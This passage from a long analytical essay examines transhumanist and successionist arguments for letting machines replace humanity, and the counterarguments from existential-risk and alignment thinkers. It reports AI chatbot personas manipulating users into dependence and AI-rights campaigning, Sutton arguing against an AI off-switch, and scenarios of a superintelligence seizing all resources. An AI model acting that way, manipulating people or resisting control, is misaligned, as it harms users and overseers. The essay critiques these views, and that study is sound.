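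Sandberg answers that the cost of technology usually falls steeply compared with wages, and that new technologies now spread from rich to poor in much less than a human generation. He thinks regulation that keeps prices up may cause more inequality than the technology itself. His answer is fairly good for life extension. A treatment that reached the poor fifteen years after the rich would come too late for many people, which is a grave injustice, but those who lived to receive it would get the full benefit.

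It is a worse answer for intelligence, because part of the advantage comes from being ahead of other people. Kurzweil expects less than a decade between the first connections to the cloud and a millionfold gain. On that schedule, people who joined even five years late might find early adopters already in control of the economy and the law. A company that rented out artificial neurons could also raise the price or cut the connection, whereas nobody can take back a vaccine. Bostrom makes wide access a condition of fully realising the transhumanist ideal, so he would regard such a world as a failure. He doesn't explain how to prevent it, and his 2008 defence of becoming posthuman sets social inequality aside. Altman shares the worry, and in September 2026 he named the concentration of power as one of his two great dangers.

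### Merging out of fear

Morphological freedom includes the freedom to refuse, but some advocates of merging with machines leave little room for it. Altman writes that the process "probably cannot be stopped". Torres quotes Kurzweil as saying that people who don't upgrade themselves "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* criticizes such talk for almost always presenting the future as inevitable.

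A defender of merger could reply that people often choose freely under threat, as when a patient consents to heart surgery because she would otherwise die. But the surgeon didn't cause her disease, whereas OpenAI is trying to build the superhuman AI that Altman once thought people would have to merge with. It has also invested in a company working on connecting people to AI.

The disabled patients Sandberg discusses are in a more similar position. Nobody forces treatment on them, but powerful people can make refusal expensive and shameful, so he thought a ban on force would not protect them. By the same reasoning, people who refused implants would need to be able to keep their jobs, property and political influence. Fear also undermines Bostrom's account of how a person survives enhancement, because the conditions he thinks make survival most plausible include gradual change and free, competent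 choice. A worker who lets her brain be altered hastily because her employer expects it would meet neither condition.

Engineers would have to build machines that do not endanger unaugmented people in order to protect those who refuse to merge with machines. If they can, nobody needs to merge to survive, but if they can't, the right to refuse is worth very little. Bostrom's argument avoids this difficulty, because a 90-year-old who wants another healthy year has the same reason to want it whether or not machines are dangerous.

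## The case for letting machines succeed humanity

Defenders of machine succession can admit that a 90-year-old who wants another healthy year would lose it if machines replaced her, but they think other things count too, such as what humanity leaves behind and how much good the universe will eventually contain. Hans Moravec regards intelligent machines as humanity's children, and the computer scientist Richard Sutton thinks nobody can prevent their rise. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly considered it prejudiced to favour humans over machines. The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella hopes the machines will be more valuable than people. Supporters often combine these arguments, but each has its own premises and can fail even if the others hold.

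### Machines as children

Human beings pass on both genes and culture. Moravec argues in *Mind Children* (1988) that culture has become increasingly important, and that machines do a growing share of the work of maintaining it. Once they can do all of it, human culture could continue without human genes. Parents don't usually feel wronged when their children outlive them and run the world. If machines are humanity's children in the same sense, then machines taking over from humans is another change of generation.

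Moravec called the machines "ourselves in more potent form", in a passage quoted by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025) in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. In *Robot* (1999) he concludes that people should give these heirs every advantage and bow out when they can no longer contribute. He imagines a peaceful succession, with people living in comfortable retirement on taxes paid by automated companies. In *Mind Children* he also describes a robot surgeon copying a patient's brain into a computer layer by layer, so some people could join the machines.

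The main weakness in comparing machines to children is that parents accept being succeeded because they are going to die anyway, while humanity has no fixed lifespan. A son who moves his healthy mother out of her house can't defend himself by saying that children always inherit. Most people also think of human children or other young relatives as the ones who should inherit the future. Kulveit objects that succession by machines would deny them this and would probably require force or trickery.

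The argument also depends on the machines resembling us. Being made by people is not enough to make them humanity's heirs, since people also made landmines. Moravec's machines count as offspring because they carry on human culture. If they kept the engineering but dropped the music, friendship and curiosity, he would have much less reason to be proud of them.

Sutton uses the comparison with children to argue against controlling AI. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. Most would not, but parents do restrain a child who is about to hurt someone. They also have good reason to expect that an ordinary child will grow up with human sympathies. Supporters of an off-switch for AI want one because they have no such assurance about machines.

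### Why inevitability is not a reason for welcome

Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and he has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He set out an argument for succession in four steps in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Richard Sutton*:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
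2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton infers that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to AI-augmented people. The second and third steps are plausible if researchers have enough time. The first is true today but proves less than he needs, because many countries have banned human cloning without a world government. The fourth is doubtful among humans, since the cleverest people seldom run countries, but it is more convincing when the gap in intelligence is as wide as that between humans and chimpanzees.

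Even if every step is right, the conclusion covers two very different futures. In one, augmented people come next, and the transhumanists who want to become posthuman themselves would be delighted. Sutton thinks it inevitable that people will augment their capabilities, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*

The abstract of a talk by Sutton (2026), *The future of AI*, suggests seeing AI as a stage that the universe was bound to reach, "in which case" people should meet it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". That doesn't follow, because something can be inevitable without being a reason for pride. The sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, for example, and people don't have to be proud of that. Transhumanists have particular reason to reject this inference. Ageing has been inevitable for everyone who has ever lived, and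 their movement exists largely because they refused to welcome it on those grounds.

If succession were inevitable, trying to prevent it for ever would be pointless. But its timing and the nature of the successors would still be open, and people can reasonably care a great deal about both. A man who knows he must die would still rather die at 90 than at 40. Kulveit complains that supporters often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then write as though they had shown that the forms likely to occur without intervention are good.

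Sutton's own advice suggests that people have some choice. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he urged "decentralized cooperation" in a speech in Edmonton, meaning that people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. He would have little reason to warn against centralised control if it could make no difference. He might answer that control could make the transition slower or more hostile without stopping it. That is a sensible answer, but it implies that people can decide how succession happens, which those who favour control could also argue.

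He has other reasons for optimism. He thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that people might regard them as citizens in some contexts, though he makes exceptions for systems such as self-driving vehicles. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* quotes his prediction that superintelligent agents, which he thought were several decades away, would be an "unalloyed good". These claims bear directly on whether succession would be desirable, but a state can make newcomers citizens without its existing citizens having to leave, and his prediction needs evidence of its own.

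Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, bases its version of the inevitability argument on physics. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the movement in 2022 and posts as Beff Jezos, holds that futures are more likely if matter in them has adapted to capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. One of the movement's aims is to help that process along. The principle alone can't explain why anyone should do so, since a forest fire also captures a great deal of energy and produces a great deal of entropy, and Verdon would presumably want it put out.

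Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) quotes Verdon as writing that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Taken alone, this is milder than it sounds. Someone who longed to be uploaded could agree with it, since a mind running on silicon might be an uploaded person. The statement is important because Verdon expresses no allegiance to the people who now live on that substrate either. Vox describes his programme as developing advanced AI as fast as possible, even at humanity's expense.

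The movement has famous admirers, but their admiration is poor evidence that they want machines to replace people. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints", but in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which Kulveit quotes, he says that people will always be "the masters of technology", which implies that machines will go on serving humans. Altman was boasting about speed when he posted "you cannot outaccelerate me" to Verdon, and he didn't mention machines replacing people.

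### Page's charge of speciesism

Elon Musk described his quarrel with Page in an interview with the magazine *Tablet*, which Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) presents in Chinese. Musk said he used to stay at Page's house once or twice a month, and that they talked about the future of AI dozens of times or more. At Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley, he told Page that the future must still include humans, not only machine consciousness. Page called him a speciesist for favouring humans, and Musk asked which team Page was on.

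Musk calls this the last straw. Google then had most of the best researchers, computing power and money in the field, and Musk says he founded OpenAI so that at least one important organisation would care about humanity's future. This account of his motives is flattering, but the physicist Max Tegmark also recalls the argument in his book *Life 3.0*. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Tegmark places it at the party in 2015 and says Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. The two accounts agree on the main point, though neither comes from Page.

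Page's charge rests on the argument that species, like race, doesn't matter in itself, and that a digital mind could have whatever does matter, such as feelings, plans and an understanding of its own life. If so, it would be wrong to ignore such a mind's interests just because it ran on silicon. This is a strong argument, and Bostrom and the 2009 Declaration accept most of it.

Even if being made of silicon doesn't lower a being's moral status, it doesn't follow that machines should succeed humans. Page also needs to show that wanting humans to survive means giving too little weight to digital minds. Musk, at least as he remembers it, asked for a future with both people and machines. Someone can want Welsh to survive without being prejudiced against English speakers. And if a being's material doesn't affect its status, a consistent opponent of speciesism would protect people from being pushed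 aside as firmly as she would protect machines.

Much of the quarrel was probably about facts. In Tegmark's account, Page thought the outcome would almost certainly be good if people didn't try to stop or enslave digital minds. Musk worried that AI would get out of control. Someone who rejected speciesism could share Page's forecast and expect humans to flourish too, or share Musk's and want safeguards, since an indifferent machine would be dangerous to humans, animals and other machines.

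The charge is stronger when humans and machines want the same scarce resources. If a data centre could support a million happy digital minds on the electricity one town uses, someone who gives every mind equal weight may find it hard to side with the town. The argument then shifts from prejudice to how much value each use of the electricity would produce, which is where Faggella begins.

### Faggella's worthy successor

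Faggella compares humanity to a torch whose flame is consciousness, the capacity for experience and moral value. In his view, consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and spreading it matters most. Humans may not be its best carriers. A machine might take it much further and have kinds of bliss that no human could imagine. If so, he thinks people should let the machine take over. The philosopher Derek Shiller has defended a similar conclusion.

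Faggella's premise that there are goods we haven't imagined closely resembles Bostrom's, but Bostrom wanted people to explore those goods themselves, and Faggella thinks it matters far less who does. When critics object that nobody now alive would enjoy the results, he can reply that the machines would.

A press report reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society defines a worthy successor as a mind with enough power and wisdom for people to "gladly prefer" that it, rather than humanity, decide how life develops. Faggella, who discussed the necessary traits with the journalist Robert Wright (2026), says that a worthy successor must be conscious and have what he calls autopoiesis, the ability to keep expanding its own powers and creating new kinds of value. A machine that filled the galaxy with factories but felt nothing would not qualify, nor would a conscious one that spent eternity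 in an unchanging state of contentment.

These conditions make him less eager for rapid progress than his slogan suggests. He thinks the present race to build superhuman AI is reckless, because the winner might release an unworthy machine that nobody could recall. Until a worthy one is possible, he wants people to work out what would make a successor worthy, and he wants governments to coordinate so that competition doesn't force the decision. He expects the public eventually to regard AI as the most important political issue. On London Futurists, a podcast on which he appeared, the question was framed as whether humanity should create an AI with godlike powers at all, "and if so, under what conditions". On his own podcast, in *Richard Ngo* and other episodes, Faggella asks researchers which posthuman minds would deserve to steer the future.

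Vox's Sigal Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". This doesn't refute Faggella, because the machines' lives would be valuable to them too. But it does show that the machines' happiness would not compensate the people who lost their own lives or their children's future. Bostrom's objection to replacing six billion people all at once depends on the same point.

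The torch metaphor supports less than Faggella concludes from it, because you can light a second torch without putting out the first. If conscious machines would be wonderful, that is a reason to create them, but a reason to remove humans only if humans are seriously in the way. The universe has so many other sources of energy that the machines would lose almost nothing by leaving people one planet. Faggella could answer that his definition is about who is in control and doesn't require anyone to die. People who had given up control would then depend on the machine's goodwill, which is presumably why he insists that it be wise.

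People might "gladly prefer" a machine because it was persuasive rather than good. Kulveit warns against confusing progress in persuasion with progress in moral philosophy. He points out that some personas of GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, had already induced users to give them resources, become emotionally dependent on them and campaign for AI rights. A much more capable machine could pass Faggella's test by persuading its judges. Consciousness is no easier to check, since a machine trained on human writing could describe an inner life whether or not it had one.

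### Support with and without conditions

If an AI system that felt nothing killed everyone and converted the asteroid belt into power stations, Faggella would have to call it a catastrophe, because consciousness would have died out. Moravec should agree, unless the system carried on human culture. Verdon's stated principle gives him no reason to object, since the system would be intelligent and capture a great deal of energy.

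Faggella therefore supports succession only under conditions, whereas e/acc, by its own account, comes close to supporting it unconditionally. Sutton is harder to place because his talks present the next step as good without saying what it must be like. But he told the interviewer quoted by Slashdot that there wasn't "anything sacred about human DNA" and that humanity's disappearance would be acceptable if people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. That is a condition, though he gives no test for whether it has been met.

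The conditions placed on succession make a large practical difference. Faggella and Bostrom could agree on almost everything that should happen now, including slowing development of the most dangerous systems and searching for ways to tell what a machine is like before anyone releases it. They would disagree only once a machine had met the conditions. Someone who supports succession without conditions would see most of that caution as an obstacle.

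Even Kulveit, who considers successionist ideologies false and dangerous, allows that a future version of humanity might choose some kind of handover. He thinks people should first become much wiser, individually and collectively. A decision they made after long reflection would differ greatly from one that a few companies made for everybody by winning a race.

### The New York symposium

In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor at the New York Academy of Sciences. He had held an earlier one in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. Samuel attended the New York meeting for Vox, on condition that she name only the keynote speakers. She reports that the audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence the US government's AI policy.

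Not everyone there agreed with the organiser. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be "a tool that allows human flourishing". Faggella called him brave and told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. In his own talk, Faggella contrasted "cosmic questions" with a morality tied for ever to "23 chromosomes", and the audience applauded loudly.

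Afterwards, a couple of dozen people went for drinks on a hotel balcony, where a biologist said he wanted AI to work out how best to merge with humans and then control both its own evolution and theirs. He said that only a select group of people would make it through the transformation. A researcher from a major AI company said that "on the cosmic level" he was "okay with" no humans surviving, because AI systems had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on in them.

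His reason is a very thin version of Moravec's inheritance argument. The Library of Alexandria's large collection of Greek writing would not have reassured a Greek whose city was about to be destroyed. The biologist's plan fits the case for merger no better, because it doesn't guarantee any particular person's survival and gives the machine the choices that Bostrom wanted each person to make freely.

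Samuel concludes that successionism is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. Her report shows that some people who work on advanced AI hold it, including at least one who would accept human extinction. It can't show how many do, because Faggella chose the guests, some of them preferred enhancement or merger, and attending didn't imply agreement, as Carson's presence shows. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism, may give a fairer estimate when he says that believers are few but "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence".

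### Musk and the biological bootloader

Musk's position has become less clear since he quarrelled with Page. In August 2014 he posted, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was unfortunately more and more likely. Arena's *The Silicon Man* sets that post beside one from April 2025, in which he repeated that humanity increasingly appeared to be a bootloader but expressed no regret. In October 2026 he wrote that "propagating super intelligence to the stars" was "a great success condition for a biological bootloader".

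Mother Jones' *Elon Musk hopes his new factory will help AI supplant life on Earth* (2026) takes Musk to mean that humanity would fulfil its cosmic purpose by building an AI that "tramples us all" on its way across the universe, and counts him as a supporter of successionism. Oligarch Watch's *The billionaires who think humanity is just a warm-up act* had already interpreted the 2025 post in much the same way. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) interprets him more mildly, as turning an old warning into a description of possible success while remaining concerned about AI safety.

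Musk didn't mention trampling in his post; Mother Jones added the violence. His metaphor partly supports the magazine's reading, because a bootloader has nothing left to do once the main program is running. But Musk named a condition under which a bootloader would have succeeded. He didn't say that people are nothing more than bootloaders, or that they should disappear once the machines have left.

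Musk answered the question more directly in the *Tablet* interview, which appeared on 1 December 2026. According to Huxiu, he said that digital intelligence would exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, and that even trillions of people could not keep up with it. But he thought humanity should remain as a final safeguard, because people are resilient on Earth and nobody knows how robust digital minds will be. His favourite future is the one in Iain M. Banks's *Culture* novels, where friendly superintelligences look after people and help them flourish. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026) likewise reports that he wants both biological and digital intelligence to expand.

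The interview is strong evidence against the claim that Musk wants people gone. But his argument about safety is a weak reason for keeping them, because it would no longer apply once engineers had made digital minds robust enough. Months earlier, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk no longer seemed very concerned about whether humans survived and would be content as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. He also warned that Musk often says things that are plainly false, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single remark.

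Most of these statements are consistent if Musk ranks the possible futures. He may think it best for humans and machines to flourish together and worst for all intelligence to die out, with a civilisation of machines alone in between. On that reading, Musk is telling people in the October post how they could still have achieved something if the best outcome proved impossible. Moravec and Faggella would be satisfied with a good machine civilisation from the start.

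### Why the belief may spread

Kulveit asks why successionism might become popular, not whether it is true. He begins with a theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will encounter and tries to reduce its errors. Conflict between two of a person's beliefs also creates pressure to resolve it. Ideas that relieve the pressure tend to spread, whether or not they are correct.

An engineer may know the arguments that advanced AI could be disastrous, work every day to make it more advanced, and think of herself as a good person. To resolve this tension, she could resign, decide that the risk is small, or decide that it is better for responsible people to build the technology first. She could also decide that replacing humanity would be a good thing, which would let her see her work as heroic and stop grieving over human skills becoming obsolete. Kulveit thinks this last solution is less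 common than the others but unsurprising. People can assemble it from familiar ideas such as faith in progress, the campaign against speciesism and Moravec's picture of machines as children.

He suggests that chatbots may spread gentler versions too. A persona that claims to be conscious, or speaks of a partnership between humans and AI, may attract users who want to protect it and pass on its ideas.

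Kulveit expects the pressure to be strongest among people closest to the development of advanced AI. The researchers at the New York symposium fit that prediction, but almost any group Faggella invited would have fit it too, and nobody has compared their beliefs with those of similar people in other fields. For now the account is a plausible hypothesis with some suggestive examples.

Even if Kulveit's psychological explanation for belief in successionism is right, it doesn't refute the view, because a belief people hold partly out of fear of the alternative can still be true. Kulveit recognises this and argues against successionism itself in an appendix. One reader complained that it was bad form to psychologise opponents before answering them, and that somebody could write much the same essay about people who fear AI. Kulveit replied that he had overlapping concerns about beliefs in AI doom.

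His account does reduce the weight that outsiders should give to the opinions of people in the industry. If AI researchers were unusually likely to welcome succession, their agreement would be weak evidence that their work was good, because it could come from their unusually strong need to believe this rather than from seeing something the rest of us had missed.

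## How existential risk and alignment changed the argument

Kulveit's engineer can feel heroic about building humanity's replacements only if she assumes they will do something worthwhile with the world. Two transhumanists, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, probably did more than anyone else to undermine that assumption. Both wanted superintelligence, and the young Yudkowsky wanted it as soon as possible, but they came to think that an intelligent civilisation could replace humanity and contain almost nothing of value.

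### Bostrom's four kinds of disaster

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is a personal misfortune that its owner can endure. Genocide is local but terminal, because it destroys a people or cripples it for good. An existential risk is both global and terminal, meaning the bad outcome would either annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war fought with conventional weapons doesn't qualify, however horrible, because humanity could recover from it.

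He divides these disasters into four classes:

- In a **bang**, intelligent life dies out fairly suddenly. For example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.
- In a **crunch**, human life goes on but people permanently lose the chance of developing into posthumans. A world government with advanced surveillance might freeze society for ever, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.
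- In a **shriek**, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable. An uploaded person might improve her own mind until she could overpower everyone else, then stop them from uploading and arrange the world to suit herself.
- In a **whimper**, a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses the things people value, perhaps because those who spend time on them can't compete with those who don't.

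Nobody needs to die early in what Bostrom calls a crunch. People could go on marrying, farming and singing for a million years, and he would still count it as an existential disaster because they would never become posthuman. He is therefore concerned with protecting a desirable posthuman future rather than *Homo sapiens* as such. In a note, he describes that future as a society of highly enhanced beings "that we might one day be able to become". He accepts that renouncing advanced technology would guarantee a disaster. Someone who likes the present human condition could fairly object that he has built the transhumanist goal into the definition of catastrophe. If she hopes that her descendants will live roughly as she does, she won't see why that belongs in the same category as an asteroid that destroys the species.

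The definition is harder to apply to machines. The superintelligence that dismantles the solar system is intelligent and comes from Earth, so on a generous reading of "life", Earth-originating intelligent life has survived. Bostrom nevertheless lists badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs and flawed superintelligence among the shrieks, so he clearly doesn't think it is enough for some intelligence to survive. Listing it twice matters little, because humanity's potential is lost either way.

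Bostrom comes closest to the dispute over succession when he asks whether a desirable future has to include the people now alive, many of whom very much want not to die. If their survival makes up a large part of what is desirable, then even a smooth transition to a posthuman world eighty years later would be a shriek, because almost everyone alive in 2002 would have died before it happened, unless cryonics had preserved them. The deaths that occur every day would already be part of the disaster, which is a reason to hurry. If the survival of people now alive is only a small part, humanity could lose every one of them and still fulfil nearly all its potential. That would be a reason to take as long as safety requires. Bostrom calls this question a "profound axiological problem", meaning a problem about what is valuable, and declines to resolve it.

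His rule of thumb, which he calls Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. In 2002 he wanted to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. He counted superintelligence as protective, so he did not think the rule meant delaying AI. He reasoned that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that it could help them survive other inventions, such as self-replicating nanomachines.

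In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom replaced the four classes with a tidier scheme. He also made the value judgement explicit by defining the second kind of loss as the destruction of the potential for *desirable* future development. Under that definition, deciding whether a machine civilisation would be an existential catastrophe requires first deciding whether it would be desirable.

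### Intelligence without experience

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes how humanity could gradually be replaced without any machine rebelling. In his scenario, some people upload themselves and make many copies. Engineers then learn to separate the faculties of these minds and connect a language module from one to a planning module from another. Uploads who outsource their arithmetic, then their use of language, and finally the decisions about their own lives get more done than those who insist on doing everything themselves. Over time, those who keep their own faculties lose out, and the economy may end up consisting of modules and vast colonies of modules, some far more intricate than any human mind, with no conscious being among them.

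Bostrom calls this an "uninhabited society", with abundant wealth and technology but nobody to benefit from them. He thinks it would be worthless because it wouldn't contain "even the right kind of machines", meaning conscious ones whose welfare matters. He is explicit that the absence of biological humans isn't the reason. He can therefore agree with Page that minds made of silicon can matter, and still hold that a machine civilisation could have no value.

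In his second scenario the workers stay conscious but do only drab, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Humour, love, sport and philosophy have disappeared because they are no longer profitable. People can afford such things today partly because humans reproduce slowly and often want few children. Uploads could copy themselves almost instantly, and their numbers might double in days. No economy could grow that fast, so average income would fall towards subsistence level, and anyone who spent time on music would have less money for making copies.

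Bostrom doubts that music would survive, like the peacock's tail, as a way of showing off. Lenders already trust bank statements more than Rolex watches, and if auditors could inspect an upload's mind directly, display would be a wasteful way for it to prove its quality. Some displays also have no value in themselves, such as macho posturing that ends in gang violence.

Verdon's enthusiasm for whatever captures the most energy comes close to what Bostrom calls the Panglossian view, which holds that evolution has produced ever better things and will continue to do so. Bostrom argues that past progress may have been luck. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, observers would exist only on the remaining planets, and they would see an unbroken record of success in their own past.

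He sees no strong reason to expect or rule out the conditions that would produce either scenario. Every efficient mind may have to be conscious, in which case the uninhabited society couldn't arise, though the joyless one still could. His remedy is a "singleton", a single decision-making power at the highest level, which might tax the relentless workers to keep the hobbyists competitive. It could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. But a power strong enough to steer evolution could also stop it, so using a singleton to prevent a whimper carries some risk of causing a crunch.

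### Yudkowsky's change of mind

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky recalls borrowing *True Names*, by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, from a library. He read there that human history would reach a kind of singularity, after which the world would "pass beyond our understanding", and he knew at once how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published the essay *Staring into the Singularity*.

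Yudkowsky's email *Sites* (1996) announced an essay as of interest to all humans on the planet. The essay was meant to impress on readers how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be, and it offered an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" These ideas fit together badly, because if nobody can understand what such beings would do, nobody can be confident that hurrying towards them is wise. Yudkowsky reconciled them with an assumption he later criticised, that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what was right and do it. If the assumption were true, there would be little point in taking humanity's side against the machines, because in any disagreement the machines would presumably be right.

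Others in the movement were more cautious. In August 1998, in a draft entry for the FAQ, Bostrom wrote that the "big question" was how to maximise the chances that superintelligence would benefit humans rather than harm them. He thought the answer would need economists, philosophers, politicians and even science-fiction writers as well as computer scientists. Yudkowsky was more concerned with creating superintelligence. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out the technologies and resources needed to reach the Singularity and proposed an institution to bring it about. The Singularity Institute followed in July 2000.

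Within a year he had begun to treat the machine's goals as a problem its builders had to solve. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), written for the institute, he argued that an AI would not have human motives by default. It would neither resent its makers, as robots in films do, nor care about them, so they would have to design benevolence into it. He later considered the designs he proposed there inadequate.

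Eliezer Yudkowsky described his original mistake in a series of blog posts in 2008. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalls that as a young man he always wore his seat belt because he understood that he could die. But he had grown up loving technology and thought that the future was indestructible. Even after he admitted that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity, he "still believed the Singularity was invulnerable". He thought that if people lived to see it, it would be too smart to go wrong. He changed his mind when he recognized that nothing in nature would have stopped him from building the wrong machine and destroying everything he meant to save.

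A man who changes his mind on the question he has devoted his life to deserves some credit for honesty. But his reversal is weak evidence that he is right now, because he was also very confident before, so his argument has to be judged on its merits.

### Why an unaligned machine would not be an heir

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) contains the best-known version. Set out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

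1. Intelligence doesn't fix goals. A mind could understand human love perfectly and use the knowledge to sell chocolates. Bostrom later named this the orthogonality thesis.
2. Human values have many parts. People want happiness, but also truth, friendship, freedom, variety, fairness and much else, and no short formula captures them all.
3. Some of the parts are indispensable. Losing just one of them can make a future worthless even if all the others remain.
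4. So a future that a machine shapes will contain almost nothing of worth unless the machine has inherited human values reliably and in detail.

He supports the third step by removing one human value at a time. A machine with every human value except the dislike of boredom might work out which single experience is best and replay it identically across the galaxy forever. A machine that lacked only the concern that somebody be there to have the experiences might fill the universe with varied, ingenious activity that nobody felt, as in Bostrom's uninhabited society.

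Some philosophers would reject the first step because they think, much as the young Yudkowsky did, that moral truths motivate any fully rational mind. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts something like the first step but draws the opposite conclusion. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* (2026), he complains that doomsday scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He is right that an intelligent machine need not seek power for its own sake, but the machine in Bostrom's example had no such aim. Its goal was to solve a mathematical problem, and the solar system was useful for that.

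The third step is more open to dispute. Human cultures have differed enormously about honour, sex, gods and liberty, but few people would call ancient Egyptian civilisation worthless because it lacked some of their own values. This suggests that a civilisation can depart a good deal from our values and still be worth something. Yudkowsky could answer that every Egyptian had a human brain, and so had boredom, affection and curiosity without anyone designing them in, whereas a machine might not have them. A pharaoh also couldn't remake everything within reach to suit his tastes, so things he didn't value could survive in places he didn't control. The argument is therefore strongest for a single, very powerful machine that pursues its goals without limit, and weaker for a world in which many machines with different flaws restrain one another.

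Page might say that judging the future by human values at all is speciesist. Yudkowsky replies that people who try to appreciate alien minds are still using human values, because curiosity about strangers and pleasure in variety are things humans happen to care about. A machine built without those values wouldn't appreciate humans in return, and it might also destroy other forms of life that humans would delight in.

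If the four steps are sound, an unaligned machine would not carry on human culture as Moravec hoped. It could store every poem ever written without valuing any of them, and might delete them when it needed the space.

The argument distinguishes two easily confused questions: whether the people who exist now will survive, and whether the things they value will.

| | What people value continues | What people value is lost |
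|---|---|---|
| **Existing people continue** | They become posthuman at their own pace, alongside machines that share their aims | They survive as uploads, but competition leaves them nothing except drudgery |
| **Existing people do not continue** | Conscious machines replace them and keep up love, art and curiosity | A superintelligence turns the solar system into a calculating device |

Moravec and Faggella would be content with something like the bottom-left future. Yudkowsky argues that this future is a tiny target, whether or not it would be bad. He thinks people who build superintelligence without solving alignment, trusting that it will turn out to be a worthy child, will almost certainly end up in the bottom right. Other transhumanists, including the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, dispute that the target is so small.

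The table also shows why alignment can't settle the whole dispute. Both futures on the left require machines with good values, so someone who had solved alignment would still have to decide whether to use the solution for the sake of existing people or whatever might replace them.

### Whether an unaligned machine could still be valuable

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, asked in *When Is Unaligned AI Morally Valuable?* (2018) whether a future could be good even if the machines in it didn't share human preferences. If AI systems spread through the universe and achieved their aims, he thought this might be good either because they were aligned and shared our aims, or because they flourished on their own terms and we were glad for them. He thought alignment was by far the better bet but took the second possibility seriously as a fallback.

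Christiano guessed that a future run by an unaligned AI might have about a quarter of the value of an aligned one. If an aligned future is worth 100 and a dead universe nothing, the unaligned future has an expected worth of 25. He stressed that he was very unsure, and that more thought might lower the fraction to nothing or raise it above 90%. The guess conflicts with the strongest reading of *Value is Fragile*, on which the figure should be close to zero. But it gives little support to anyone who would hand over the universe to whatever machine came first. Christiano calls an AI a good successor only if he would prefer giving it control to a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of solving alignment, which is worth 90 on the same scale.

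He also questioned the comparison with children, suggesting that it is just as accurate to compare AI systems to the corporations people create. Optimists picture humanity's mechanical offspring spreading among the stars and making their own strange sort of art, but one could equally picture an automated soft-drinks company doing the same in pursuit of its own strange sort of profit. This is a better objection to Moravec than any appeal to human superiority, because even someone who accepts that machines could be worthy heirs still needs a reason to think these ones would be.

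He thinks the most promising candidates might be minds that evolved in a simulated world under pressures like those that shaped humans. Such minds would be more likely than a program optimised for a narrow task to have something resembling human concern for one another. But evolution involves a great deal of suffering, so it is unclear whether anyone has the right to put billions of simulated creatures through it to breed a successor.

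Christiano was mainly concerned with the rest of the universe and largely set aside what would happen to people on Earth. His essay does not address a person's fear for her own life, and an estimate of 25 or even 90 would not address it either.

### Whether machines inherit values from human writing

In 2009 it was natural to imagine programmers trying to write human values down and leaving something out. Developers of language models instead train them on an immense quantity of human writing, then adjust them with human feedback. The models may learn human values from that writing. The researcher at Faggella's symposium who was "okay with" human extinction was relying on a version of this hope.

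In 2022, the AI researcher Katja Grace compared teaching machines values to teaching them what human faces look like. Nobody can write a complete definition of a human face, and a face with one feature missing would be badly wrong. Yet image generators learned from photographs to produce convincing faces, and they don't usually leave out the nose. If machines can learn something so intricate from examples, they may learn values in the same way.

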